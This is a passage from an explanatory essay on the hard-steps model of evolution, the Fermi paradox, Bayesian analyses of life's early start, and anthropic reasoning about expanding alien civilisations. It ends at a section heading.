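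Finding a second, independent example of a transition would be far more informative about its difficulty than dating the first more accurately. Many-celled life seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so it cannot be extremely unlikely. Finding life with a separate origin would likewise show that the first step, the origin of life, is not extremely unlikely. But finding complex cells from 3 billion years ago, more than a billion years earlier than the present evidence, would not rule out an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years for such cells to evolve.

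The model also leads to a prediction about red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable as Earth throughout that time, then with even two hard steps, each would be about 40,000 times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that red dwarf planets will prove very poor places for complex life. But the average time each step takes cancels out of this comparison, so confirming the prediction would be evidence that there were several hard steps, but not of how hard they were.

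### Why an early start need not mean an easy one

Life seems to have appeared within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable. This may be weaker evidence that life starts easily than many scientists have thought, because later evolution took so long. If getting from the first cells to people always takes about 3.5 billion years, then anyone on a 4.5-billion-year-old planet will find that life began in its first billion years, however hard it is for life to start.

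*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) calculates how strongly life's early start suggests that life begins easily, after allowing for this effect. It compares the time life could have taken to appear with the longest it could have taken while still leaving time for observers to evolve. If those times were 0.2 and 3 billion years, the early start is about 15 times as likely if life begins very easily as it is if life begins with great difficulty. With dates that were also defensible, giving 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, it is only 1.1 times as likely.

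They then tried three priors for the rate at which life starts, from 0.001 to 1,000 times per billion years. A prior spread evenly over rates implied that life starts easily, while one spread evenly over waiting times implied that it is very hard to start. In both cases the evidence changed almost nothing. They found that an influential 2002 calculation by Lineweaver and Davis, which concluded that life is probably common, had used a prior much like the first. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) had also found that life's early start could not rule out its having begun only once in the universe.

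Spiegel and Turner preferred the log-uniform prior, under which the evidence reduced the probability that life starts less than once per billion years from 50% to about 12%. However, that result depends on setting the lowest possible rate at 0.001 per billion years. If the range extends down to 10⁻²² per billion years, at which life would start about once in the observable universe, the same formula gives nearly 40%.

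Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to avoid the choice of prior. Spiegel and Turner had assumed particular values for the time that evolution needs after life begins, but Kipping estimated this from the date of humanity's arrival. He then compared two extreme cases, one where life starts almost at once and one where it usually takes far longer than the planet has. If intelligence is itself a slow step, the odds in favour of a fast start are

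*T* ÷ (2 × *t*),

where *T* is the habitable window and *t* is the longest that life could have taken to appear. With a window of 5.3 billion years and undisputed fossils from 0.94 billion years into it, the odds are 2.8 to 1. Disputed carbon traces from 0.3 billion years in would raise them to 8.7 to 1. Kipping showed that if intelligence evolves faster than this, the odds are higher still, so he treated these figures as minimums.

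A newer estimate, from a molecular clock study, dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only 0.2 billion years after the first oceans. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, put this date into the formula and got odds of 13 to 1 in favor of life starting quickly, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians often call strong evidence. The odds stayed above that threshold no matter how long the biosphere was assumed to last. Kipping cautioned that the date may not hold up to scrutiny and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

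But the odds depend heavily on the 2 in the formula, which is the number of hard steps in the slow case (life and intelligence). If there were several hard steps after life began, the formula becomes *T* ÷ (*n* × *t*), where *n* is the total number of hard steps, including the origin of life. With five hard steps in total, the odds fall from 13 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and the fossil date used in 2020 gives little better than even odds. More hard steps after the origin of life leave less time for the origin, so on planets that produce observers, life will tend to have started early however hard it was. Kipping's figures are minimums only if everything between the first cell and humanity counts as a single step.

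Comparing two extremes still requires deciding how likely each was to begin with, and odds of 5 to 1 would not persuade someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against. Kipping regarded the extremes as equally plausible. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) explains the reasoning, which Kipping has also used with Geraint Lewis. Someone who drops an unknown compound into many beakers of water should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or hardly any, because an even split would require finely balanced chemistry. This is a sensible reason to doubt that life starts on half of suitable planets, but it doesn't help in deciding between one in a thousand and one in 10²⁰.

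Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, showed that the earlier formulas are compatible. Brewer's covers only the date when life began, while Kipping's also covers the date when humans arrived. The 2026 paper adds a third piece of evidence, which is that at least one observer exists somewhere. That counts against life being so rare that even the whole universe would probably have none. Above that floor, the evidence barely distinguishes one very low rate from another. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities. (Their method takes our existence to be weak evidence about how common life is, which a supporter of the self-indication assumption would reject.)

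Chemistry might eventually give an answer that does not depend on dates. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) considers whether the first cells could have assembled themselves on the early Earth. It argues that a purely random chemical soup loses too much information, so some structure carrying information must have come before Darwinian evolution, but it cannot show that life was bound to begin.

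Life could be common even if intelligence is rare. Kipping's 2020 analysis gave odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun, which is close to no evidence either way. If life starts easily, its origin is not a hard step, but the other candidate steps could still be hard enough that the reachable universe contains only one civilisation.

### Replacing single guesses with distributions

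Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, asked how likely it is that humanity is alone, given everything scientists don't know. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars. People often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts and the time for which civilisations remain detectable. Most people use a single best guess for each factor.

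Sandberg and colleagues use a simplified example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for every factor, that chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small together and make the product tiny.

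Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates the point with a coin flip. If heads means 10 billion alien civilisations and tails means none, the average number is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" first randomly recombines other researchers' published estimates for each factor in the Drake equation. This gives a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The 10% figure is fragile, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 20%, because it depends on a few very pessimistic estimates.

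"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also uses its own distributions for the factors in the Drake equation, which give a 52% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The mean number of civilisations per galaxy is still 27 million, although the median is only 0.32. The chance that we are alone in the reachable universe would be slightly higher than 38%, because it has about a twentieth of the observable universe's volume.

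Nearly all of this comes from the rate at which life starts. Their middle estimate was generous, at one origin of life per habitable planet, but they gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much of a planet's surface was suitable or how large a molecule had to form by chance. Even with the most optimistic published values for everything else, they found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude, the same curve would give about 13% and 1%.

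So the general argument about single guesses is sound, but the paper's estimate of the chance that we are alone in the universe depends on accepting a very wide range for one unknown. The paper also isn't independent support for Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, because Sandberg and Drexler worked on both papers, and both use protein folding to argue that extremely low rates are possible.

The calculation also leaves out life's early start because Carter's selection effect weakens that evidence, but even weak evidence can matter when the prior is this wide. Applying Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 to the optimistic version would reduce the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 32% to about 5%, and odds of 5 to 1 would reduce it to about 10%. However, Sandberg and colleagues allowed only three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in how often life leads to intelligence. If complex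 cells or language could have been as hard as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest, that range is too narrow, and widening it would raise the chance that we are alone.

Finally, Sandberg and colleagues took account of the empty sky. The increase depends on what they assumed astronomers would have noticed:

| Evidence considered | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
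| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that civilisations usually spread and that we would know if one had arrived. The third row assumes a 50% chance that using most of a galaxy's starlight is possible, and a 1% chance that any given civilisation manages it.

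In every case, finding no sign of other civilisations lowered the estimate of how often life starts far more than the estimate of how long civilisations last. The middle estimate for life fell by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, and the one for lifetimes by about two at most. The estimate that was most uncertain beforehand changes most. If biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, the same lack of evidence for other civilisations would become a stronger reason to worry about humanity's future.

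## Were there any hard steps at all?

In a February 2025 paper in Science Advances, Mills and colleagues dispute Carter's assumption that nothing in the environment held evolution back. They argue that the planet's surface became fit for one kind of life after another, mainly because oxygen built up in the air, and that each kind appeared fairly soon after it could survive. On this account, humans "arrived on time", as co-author Jennifer Macalady put it in Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*.

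### When each kind of life could first survive

For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event, the level rose permanently above a hundred-thousandth of today's. Most estimates for the next billion years or more are between 1% and 10% of today's level. Oxygen settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues compare this history with the needs of the five most popular candidates for hard steps:

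| Candidate | What may have held it back | When that changed (billion years ago) | Present by (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | No oceans; sterilising impacts | 4.5–3.9 | 3.7 |
| Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis | Hot seas, or too little land and fresh water | Unknown | 2.4 |
| Complex cells | Oxygen below 0.001–0.4% of today's level | 2.2 or earlier | 1.65 |
| Animals | Oxygen below 0.1–1% of today's level | Disputed; 2.2 at the earliest | 0.6 |
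| Humans | Oxygen below 53–59% of today's level | 0.4 | 0 |

The evidence is best for humans. The minimum oxygen level they need is estimated from the highest places where people live permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much oxygen for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Open fires need even more, about 88% of today's level, so an industry based on burning fuel could not have begun any earlier.

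If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1 billion years, the date of their arrival is weak evidence of how hard they were to produce. A hard step would be about equally likely to happen at any point in those 1.4 billion years, so it would come as early as humans did 29% of the time. An easy step that took 400 million years on average would make the actual date only about 1.3 times as likely as a hard step would. The rise of oxygen therefore removes a reason to think that humans were improbable, without giving much reason to think the opposite.

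The case is weaker for animals. Some reconstructions show enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils, which would mean something else delayed them. Others show oxygen staying near or below the required level until about the time animals appeared.

An experiment with yeast suggests that a little oxygen might be worse for large bodies than none. Clusters of yeast cells became much larger when researchers grew them with no oxygen, or with 72% of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27%. Unlike yeast, however, the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had beating threads that could have drawn oxygen-bearing water through a colony, so the result may not apply to them.

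Complex cells needed very little oxygen, and their oldest widely accepted fossils are at least 550 million years younger than the Great Oxidation Event. That gap may shrink, as *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes new Australian fossils studied by the palaeontologist Emmanuelle Javaux. Some are hundreds of millions of years older than any previous examples of their types, and they have features of modern complex cells. An early date would fit the idea that such cells evolve readily once there is oxygen. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* reports that enzymes cells use to breathe oxygen evolved after the gas had built up, which is a smaller example of the same pattern.

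Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the two earliest candidates, because both came before the air contained any. Heat is the proposed barrier to photosynthesis. Some chemical evidence suggests that the early seas were hotter than 70 °C, which is about the limit for the bacteria that release oxygen. But many climate models give temperatures between 0 and 40 °C, and if those are right, something else would have to explain the delay.

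### How an easy step can look unique

Biologists often treat a transition that happened only once as improbable. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so nobody counts them as a hard step. But Mills and colleagues point out that an easy transition can also leave only one surviving example.

Some innovations that seem unique may have evolved more than once, with the other examples dying out. In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old, so evidence of any repeats has had longer to disappear. He also looked at groups of species that had separately evolved the same feature fairly recently. Among those with a fossil record, 50–75% contained five species or fewer, and such small groups can easily die out.

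Plastids, which appear on one of Lingam and Loeb's lists of hard steps, show how a step that happened twice could be mistaken for one that happened once. They seemed to have arisen only once, when a complex cell took in a photosynthesising bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired something very similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, while the older event led to more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and gone extinct a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second event.

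The first success can also prevent others. Bacteria evolved two ways of getting energy from light, one better at using scarce light and the other at using scarce protein, and together they may leave no room for a third. A newcomer can even destroy the conditions in which it arose. The first life probably needed air without oxygen, so once photosynthesis had added oxygen to the air, life could not easily have started again.

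Mills and colleagues think that some combination of these effects could explain all five candidates. By one calculation they cite, life could have started at least ten times, with only one line surviving. Separate mergers of simpler cells may have produced several kinds of complex cell. At least four groups besides animals have complex bodies made of many cells, although only animal cells can swallow other cells. *Homo sapiens* may have helped drive Neanderthals and other human species to extinction.

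Nobody has yet shown that these possibilities happened. When an environmental barrier disappears, biologists generally expect several lineages to make the same advance at about the same time. The critics' argument therefore requires that extinction or competition hid that pattern at one candidate step after another.

Competition also cannot explain why no species used technology before humans, even though the air had contained enough oxygen for humans for 400 million years. Neanderthals hardly count as a separate case, because they shared nearly all of their ancestry with us. Mills and colleagues note that an ancient industrial civilisation might have left no recognisable trace, but this only means that we can't rule one out from the record.

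### What disasters do to the timing

Intelligence may also have arrived late because disasters repeatedly set evolution back. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall added disasters to Carter's model. Life moves forward one state each time it passes a step, and a disaster can send it back to an earlier state. Like Carter, they then considered only planets where intelligence appears in time.

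On those planets, disasters make the vulnerable steps happen closer together. Suppose early life must pass two hard steps before it can survive any disaster, and the second takes a trillion years on average. Suppose also that life is still fragile after the first step, and a disaster that would destroy it strikes about every 50 million years. Life will usually die out before passing the second step. Where it survives, it must have passed that step before the next disaster, so the average gap between the steps is only about 50 million years.

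In this example, life has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching the second step in time after each first step. Over 5 billion years, both steps would occur on about a fiftieth as many planets as they would without disasters. But observers on the successful planets would see that the two steps occurred close together and might conclude that at least one was easy.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tried a version of the model with six hard steps, in which frequent disasters threatened life only until it had passed the first few. The first three steps came almost together and the others were evenly spaced, so there appeared to be only four. When they made complex life more vulnerable than simple life, the steps came faster and faster towards the present. This resembles the last 500 million years, when complex animals, land vertebrates, larger brains and language all appeared. Snyder-Beattie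 and Bonsall suggest that earlier estimates may have missed some hard steps. But a series of easy steps that began when oxygen rose could produce the same acceleration.

They also tested whether disasters could explain the delay without any hard steps. In this version, each of five steps takes about a tenth of the planet's lifetime on average, so without disasters intelligence would appear in time on 97% of planets. Disasters hold back the last three steps until the disasters become rarer. The proposed disasters include gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from distant stars that could strike life across a galaxy.

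This explanation fits Earth poorly. Gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, so they don't explain why complex cells and animals took so long to evolve in the sea. Fossils also don't show big-brained animals repeatedly evolving and being wiped out by disasters. Low oxygen is a better candidate for the delay, because it would have affected life in the sea too.

### The case for keeping some hard steps

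Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays but still holds that there were hard steps. He argues that a hard step can start a slow change in the whole planet, which must finish before the next step can occur. About half a billion years passed between the start of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation Event, and more than a billion between the first complex cells and the first large animals. During the second interval, descendants of those cells may have spread onto land and broken down rock, which would have removed carbon dioxide from the air and helped cause severe ice ages.

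A total delay of 1.5 billion years reduces Watson's best estimate from four hard steps to two or three, including the appearance of humans. He thinks oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is the best of the earlier candidates. It evolved only once, in one group of bacteria, and required two separate light-gathering systems to work together with a unique catalyst that splits water. Every plant and alga acquired the ability from those bacteria. He is less sure about complex cells, because they appeared comparatively soon after oxygen did.

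He also counts humans as a hard step, because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. This is a fair objection to the idea that humans appeared as soon as they could. But a wait of that length is about as likely for an easy step as for a hard one, so it is not good evidence that humans were improbable.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* responds to Mills and colleagues with a different argument. It proposes that the origins of the genetic code and symbolic language were difficult in themselves because of how those transitions work. A cell needs molecular machinery to read its genes, but the instructions for building that machinery are in the genes. Neither is much use without the other, so evolution had to develop a working code and the machinery to read it at the same time.

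The paper compares this with an unstable balance that mathematicians call a saddle point. A ball rolling along the crest of a ridge can reach a pass only if it stays on the crest, because a small push to either side sends it down into a valley. Most evolving systems would similarly end up in stable states that lead no further. This is a reason why the code and language might have been hard, but it is still a conjecture, and it doesn't establish how long a narrow path would take to find, which could be ten million years or ten trillion.

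The physicist Paul Davies, one of its co-authors, called the case "far from proven either way" in Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025). He thinks the origin of life is the biggest unknown, because nobody knows how life began, whereas the later steps at least happened through Darwinian evolution. An environmental window also explains this step least, because it can show when life was first able to start, but not how likely it was to start then.

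Environmental windows don't entirely remove Carter's coincidence either. If our evolution had to wait for oxygen, we can still ask why Earth took about 4 billion years to build up breathable air when it will be habitable for only about 5.5 billion. Mills and colleagues suggest that other planets may build it up faster. If so, most observers would live on younger planets and humans would be unusually late, which is what Carter found implausible.

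If most planets would need much longer than they have, the hard steps were geological. The remaining possibility is that planets like Earth all take a few billion years. That is still a coincidence, but a milder one than Carter's, because oxygen levels may depend on the cooling of a planet's interior, which takes billions of years anyway, while the average time that evolution needs could have been almost anything.

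### What would tell the two accounts apart

Mills and colleagues propose two kinds of research on Earth. One is to look for lost lineages that made the same transition independently, and to find out whether competition prevented others. The other is to measure what each kind of life needs, including its limits for oxygen, temperature, acidity and salt, and then work out when Earth first met all those needs. If transitions repeatedly turn out to have happened long after conditions allowed them, that would be evidence against the environmental account.

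Other planets offer a more direct test. If there were no hard steps, planets like Earth should usually develop oxygen as they age, and the oldest might show signs of technology. Watson predicts that astronomers may find planets with air like the early Earth's, which contained gases from microbes but little oxygen, and will almost certainly find none with air like the later Earth's. Oxygen alone would not prove that a planet has life, because sunlight can release it by splitting water. Oxygen together with methane would be much better evidence, since the two gases react and disappear unless something keeps replacing them.

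Finding an oxygen-rich atmosphere produced by life would tell us more than finding none. If one of the first hundred suitable planets had such an atmosphere, photosynthesis could hardly be a one-in-a-trillion event. But complex cells or language could still be hard steps, so Watson goes too far in saying that the discovery might falsify the hard-steps model.

If astronomers found no oxygen on 30 old planets with microbes, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten such planets develop it. But they could not tell whether the fraction was one in a hundred or one in a trillion. They also wouldn't know whether the obstacle was biological, because photosynthesis might be common on planets whose rocks and volcanic gases use up the oxygen.

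### If the critics are right

The critics' claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that environmental delays explain the dates, so the dates give no reason to think there were hard steps. If it is right, the timing argument for rarity fails, and we are left with whatever we believed about the difficulty of each step before looking at the dates.

The stronger claim is that there were no hard steps, so *n* is zero. Intelligence would then be likely on any planet that followed Earth's environmental path and stayed habitable long enough. Mills suggests that another technological species might follow humans on Earth. Planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth would lose most of their advantage, because the chance of intelligence evolving would no longer grow as a power of the time available.

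Intelligence could still be rare if few planets follow that path. Mills and colleagues suggest that a planet's starting mass, composition, internal chemistry and distance from its star could act as try-once steps. With the wrong starting conditions, oxygen might never build up, or might build up too late for anything like humans to evolve.

Humanity would be alone only if these conditions were very rarely met. The earlier figure was 10¹⁷ habitable planets in the reachable universe, and intelligence is assumed here to be likely on any that follow Earth's path. If one in a million did, there would be about 100 billion civilisations, or about five per galaxy. Even if a planet had to meet four independent conditions, each with odds of one in a thousand, there would be about 100,000 civilisations, or one for every 200,000 galaxies.

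It is unclear how common Earth's path is. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis had begun, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. But in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025) used a computer model of the early Earth and found that the earlier photosynthesis began, the longer oxygen took to build up.

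Donoghue and colleagues attribute this to phosphorus, a nutrient that limits how much oxygen living things can produce. An early start to photosynthesis buries much of the phosphorus in sediments, where it stays out of reach until oxygen in the air breaks them down. In some of the model's early-start cases, the Great Oxidation never happens. If that is right, planets where photosynthesis evolves easily could be less likely to end up with breathable air.

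Life may also fail to keep its planet habitable. Donoghue and colleagues describe a proposal by Charles Lineweaver and Aditya Chopra that most young planets drift towards extreme heat or permanent ice, and that life dies out early unless it quickly begins to stabilise the climate. This "Gaian bottleneck" would make living planets rare even if life started easily. Some simulated biospheres pass through such a bottleneck, but others never encounter one.

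Finally, changes such as the rise of oxygen might themselves be improbable within a planet's lifetime. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that a version of the hard-steps model would then hold, with geological events as the steps. The power law would still apply, and intelligence could be just as rare as Carter thought.

They also describe the Great Filter as depending on the hard-steps model, but the filter would remain even if every biological step were easy. More of it would then have to lie in planets' starting conditions, in geological change, or in what happens to civilisations after they appear.

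## Does our own existence show that other civilisations are common?

Earth's history is compatible with both a crowded universe and an almost empty one. Our existence is further evidence, and it might seem more likely if civilisations are common, but the conclusion depends heavily on which of several proposed rules we use to reason from it. With the same model and the same astronomical evidence, one rule gives less than a 0.1% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, while another gives 85%.

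### One cosmos, two theories

Suppose the cosmos contains a billion regions, each the size of our reachable universe. On one theory, called Common, civilisations arise about once per region, so there are about a billion. On the other, called Rare, they arise about once per 10,000 regions, so there are about 100,000. Before considering our own existence, we think the two theories are equally likely.

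Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who could have existed. This favours theories on which more observers like us exist. Common has 10,000 times as many civilisations as Rare, so if each civilisation has about the same number of people, the odds become 10,000 to 1 in favour of Common.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called the reference class. This favours theories on which observers like us make up a larger share of that group. If the group is everyone in a young civilisation, that share is the same on both theories, so the odds stay even.

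They stay even only because the cosmos is so large. If the cosmos had only one region, the chance of at least one civilisation would be about 63% on Common but only 0.01% on Rare, so our existence would be strong evidence for Common under either rule. A large cosmos is a reasonable assumption, though. Tristan Cook explains in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) that observations suggest space is flat or nearly flat, so the universe is probably infinite or far larger than the part we can see.

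Anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011, leaves the probabilities even but changes how people should act on them. If people in many civilisations reason the same way about the same choice, they will all choose alike. Each should therefore weigh a theory by how much all their decisions together would achieve if it were true.

Suppose every civilisation can attempt a project that would do it 1 unit of good if Common is true and 100 units of harm if Rare is true. Someone who considers only their own civilisation would refuse. But if every civilisation goes ahead, the total gain is 1 billion units if Common is true, and the total loss is only 10 million if Rare is true. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing, should accept. An average utilitarian, who cares about wellbeing per person, should refuse, because the average civilisation would gain 1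 unit or lose 100. The total utilitarian therefore acts much like a believer in SIA, and the average utilitarian much like a believer in SSA.

### What is wrong with each rule

The best argument for SIA is that evidence supports whichever theory made it more likely. If the evidence is that you in particular exist, with all your memories, then a universe with 10,000 times as many people had 10,000 times as many chances to include you.

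But this seems to let people draw strong conclusions from too little evidence, which philosophers call the presumptuous philosopher problem. Brewer and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing about other planets. She starts with a log-uniform prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet, and another for the chance that life leads to observers. Under a close relative of SIA, she should become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

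The problem with SSA is instead that there is no agreed way to choose the reference class. That class might include only humans, all intelligent species, or the inhabitants of civilisations that have spread across galaxies.

SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument. Roughly 50 billion humans were born before the people now alive. If you are equally likely to hold any place in the order of all human births, there is a 95% chance that you are not in the first 5%, and therefore that fewer than a trillion people will ever live. With a wider class, such as the whole genus *Homo*, more births came before ours, so the estimated limit is higher. The statistician Radford Neal, among others, rejects this kind of reasoning.

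Brewer and colleagues think the choice of reference class matters less than it seems. Someone born in Wales has some evidence that the Welsh are a large share of the people in Britain. That conclusion stays the same if the class is the whole world, because the Welsh share of the world is the British share of the world times the Welsh share of Britain. The class only has to include everyone the question is about. If Alice's class contained only herself, she would be back to the presumptuous conclusion.

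They propose their own rule, full indexical conditioning, which multiplies two probabilities. The first is the chance that one of *M* observers has exactly Alice's memories, which is proportional to *M*. The second is the chance that an observer chosen at random from all *M* would be Alice, which is 1/*M*. *M* cancels, so the number of observers makes no difference as long as there is at least one. The rule therefore leaves the odds between Common and Rare even.

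A supporter of SIA can object that nobody made such a choice, so there is no reason to divide by *M*. Brewer and colleagues reply that the choice only describes a state of ignorance. They imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories but cannot predict which of the *M* observers the user will be. This example makes their rule coherent, but it does not show that SIA is mistaken, because it assumes the step that the two sides dispute.

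Anthropic decision theory avoids the dispute over probabilities, but it doesn't establish whether civilisations are common. Under this theory, two people with the same evidence but different ethics should act on opposite assumptions. It also requires people to treat their choices as linked to those of distant strangers whom they can never affect. Cook prefers this approach but accepts that it leaves theoretical questions open. One difficulty is that, in an infinite universe, a total utilitarian may find that no action changes the total.

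### Why humanity looks early

Hanson and colleagues use a more specific fact, the date we arrived. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and most of the time in which planets could support life may lie ahead. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest red dwarfs last about 2,000 times as long. Only about 8% of the gas between the stars has turned into stars so far.

The power law for hard steps makes this difference much larger. With three hard steps, a red dwarf planet that stayed habitable 100 times as long as Earth would be a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Nearly all civilisations should then appear on long-lived planets in the distant future.

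Hanson and colleagues calculated how early humanity arrived compared with other advanced life, assuming that no civilisation prevents another from appearing. They found that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Humanity still looked fairly early under stricter limits on habitability. With six hard steps and a maximum of 10 billion years, it was in the first 11% of advanced life to appear. With two steps and a maximum of 20 billion years, it was in roughly the first 8% to 12%.

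The newest climate models suggest only two or three hard steps, which weakens the puzzle but does not remove it. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the first 1% of civilisations even with a single hard step, unless small stars are much less suitable than large ones. If there were no hard steps, long-lived planets would have little advantage, and civilisations would appear at a fairly constant delay after their stars formed. Humanity would then not be unusually early, because it arrived well after the peak of star formation. The puzzle therefore depends on the hard-steps model being at least partly right.

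The argument from our early date also depends on a rule like SSA, because an early date is surprising only if we should expect to be typical of all the civilisations that ever exist. Under SIA, what matters is how many civilisations like ours appear at about this time, and civilisations that appear a trillion years from now don't reduce that number.

### How expanding civilisations could set a deadline

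Hanson and colleagues suggest that the late civilisations will never appear, because expanding civilisations will have taken the space first. If expanding civilisations fill most of the universe over the next several billion years, no new civilisation can start independently in the regions they hold. Red dwarf planets would then lose nearly all of the extra time they have for civilisations to evolve. Any civilisation that sees no others would have to be early, as humanity is.

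This explanation works regardless of how life develops elsewhere. The main alternative is that red dwarf planets are uninhabitable, perhaps because one side always faces the star or because flares strip away the air. Hanson and colleagues object that this alternative assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. For example, many planets seem to be covered by oceans, and most of these problems might matter little there.

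In their model, expanding civilisations start at random places, spread at the same speed in every direction, visibly change the regions they hold, and stop only when they meet each other. The model has just three parameters:

| Parameter | Evidence used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the rate of new civilisations rises with time | Number of hard steps in Earth's history | A power of 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
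| How soon they appear | Humanity's date, treated as a typical starting date | Known to within a factor of about two |
| How fast they expand | No alien regions visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

The argument that expanding civilisations spread fast depends on another selection effect. On average, when a new one starts, others should already control between a third and a half of space. If they spread slowly, some of their regions would look larger than the full Moon in our sky. But an expansion at nearly the speed of light arrives almost as soon as it becomes visible, and its arrival would have prevented us from appearing, so we are unlikely to see one. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky very poorly.

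Humanity's date can be used even if humanity never expands. Hanson and colleagues compare this to estimating the gravity on a strange planet from how high you think you could jump, which is useful even if you never jump.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is only about a thousandth of the reachable universe, so most of what humanity could reach would go to others.

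Expanding civilisations would still be rare, at about one per million galaxies. If they grow out of quiet civilisations that stay at home, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet ones for every expanding one before we could expect even one besides ours to have existed in our galaxy.

### How much the estimates depend on

These figures estimate where expanding civilisations would be if they exist, but they are not separate evidence that they do. The model treats humanity's date as a typical starting date for expansion, which already assumes that other civilisations start expanding too. The evidence that those civilisations exist is that humanity appeared surprisingly early.

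The speed estimate depends on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that if advanced civilisations usually spread without changing how space looks, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that if expansion changes how space looks too subtly for us to have noticed, the speed could be lower, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky.

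The reference class is also open to question. Hanson and colleagues compare humanity only with civilisations that have not yet expanded. Expanded civilisations would presumably contain far more people, so if the reference class includes them, it is surprising that we find ourselves on a single planet before any expansion. *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) also presents an anthropic argument against the model.

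Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, makes a simpler calculation that doesn't need hard steps. It uses only a constant rate at which civilisations start expanding, the speed at which they spread and the earliest date they could begin. If they could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, about one expanding civilisation per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by today. At close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough.

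Humanity had to appear somewhere that expanding civilisations had not reached, which limits how common they can be. The limit matters most under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which would otherwise favour ever larger numbers of civilisations. Past a certain density, more expanding civilisations leave fewer places for observers like us.

### Cook's test of the rules

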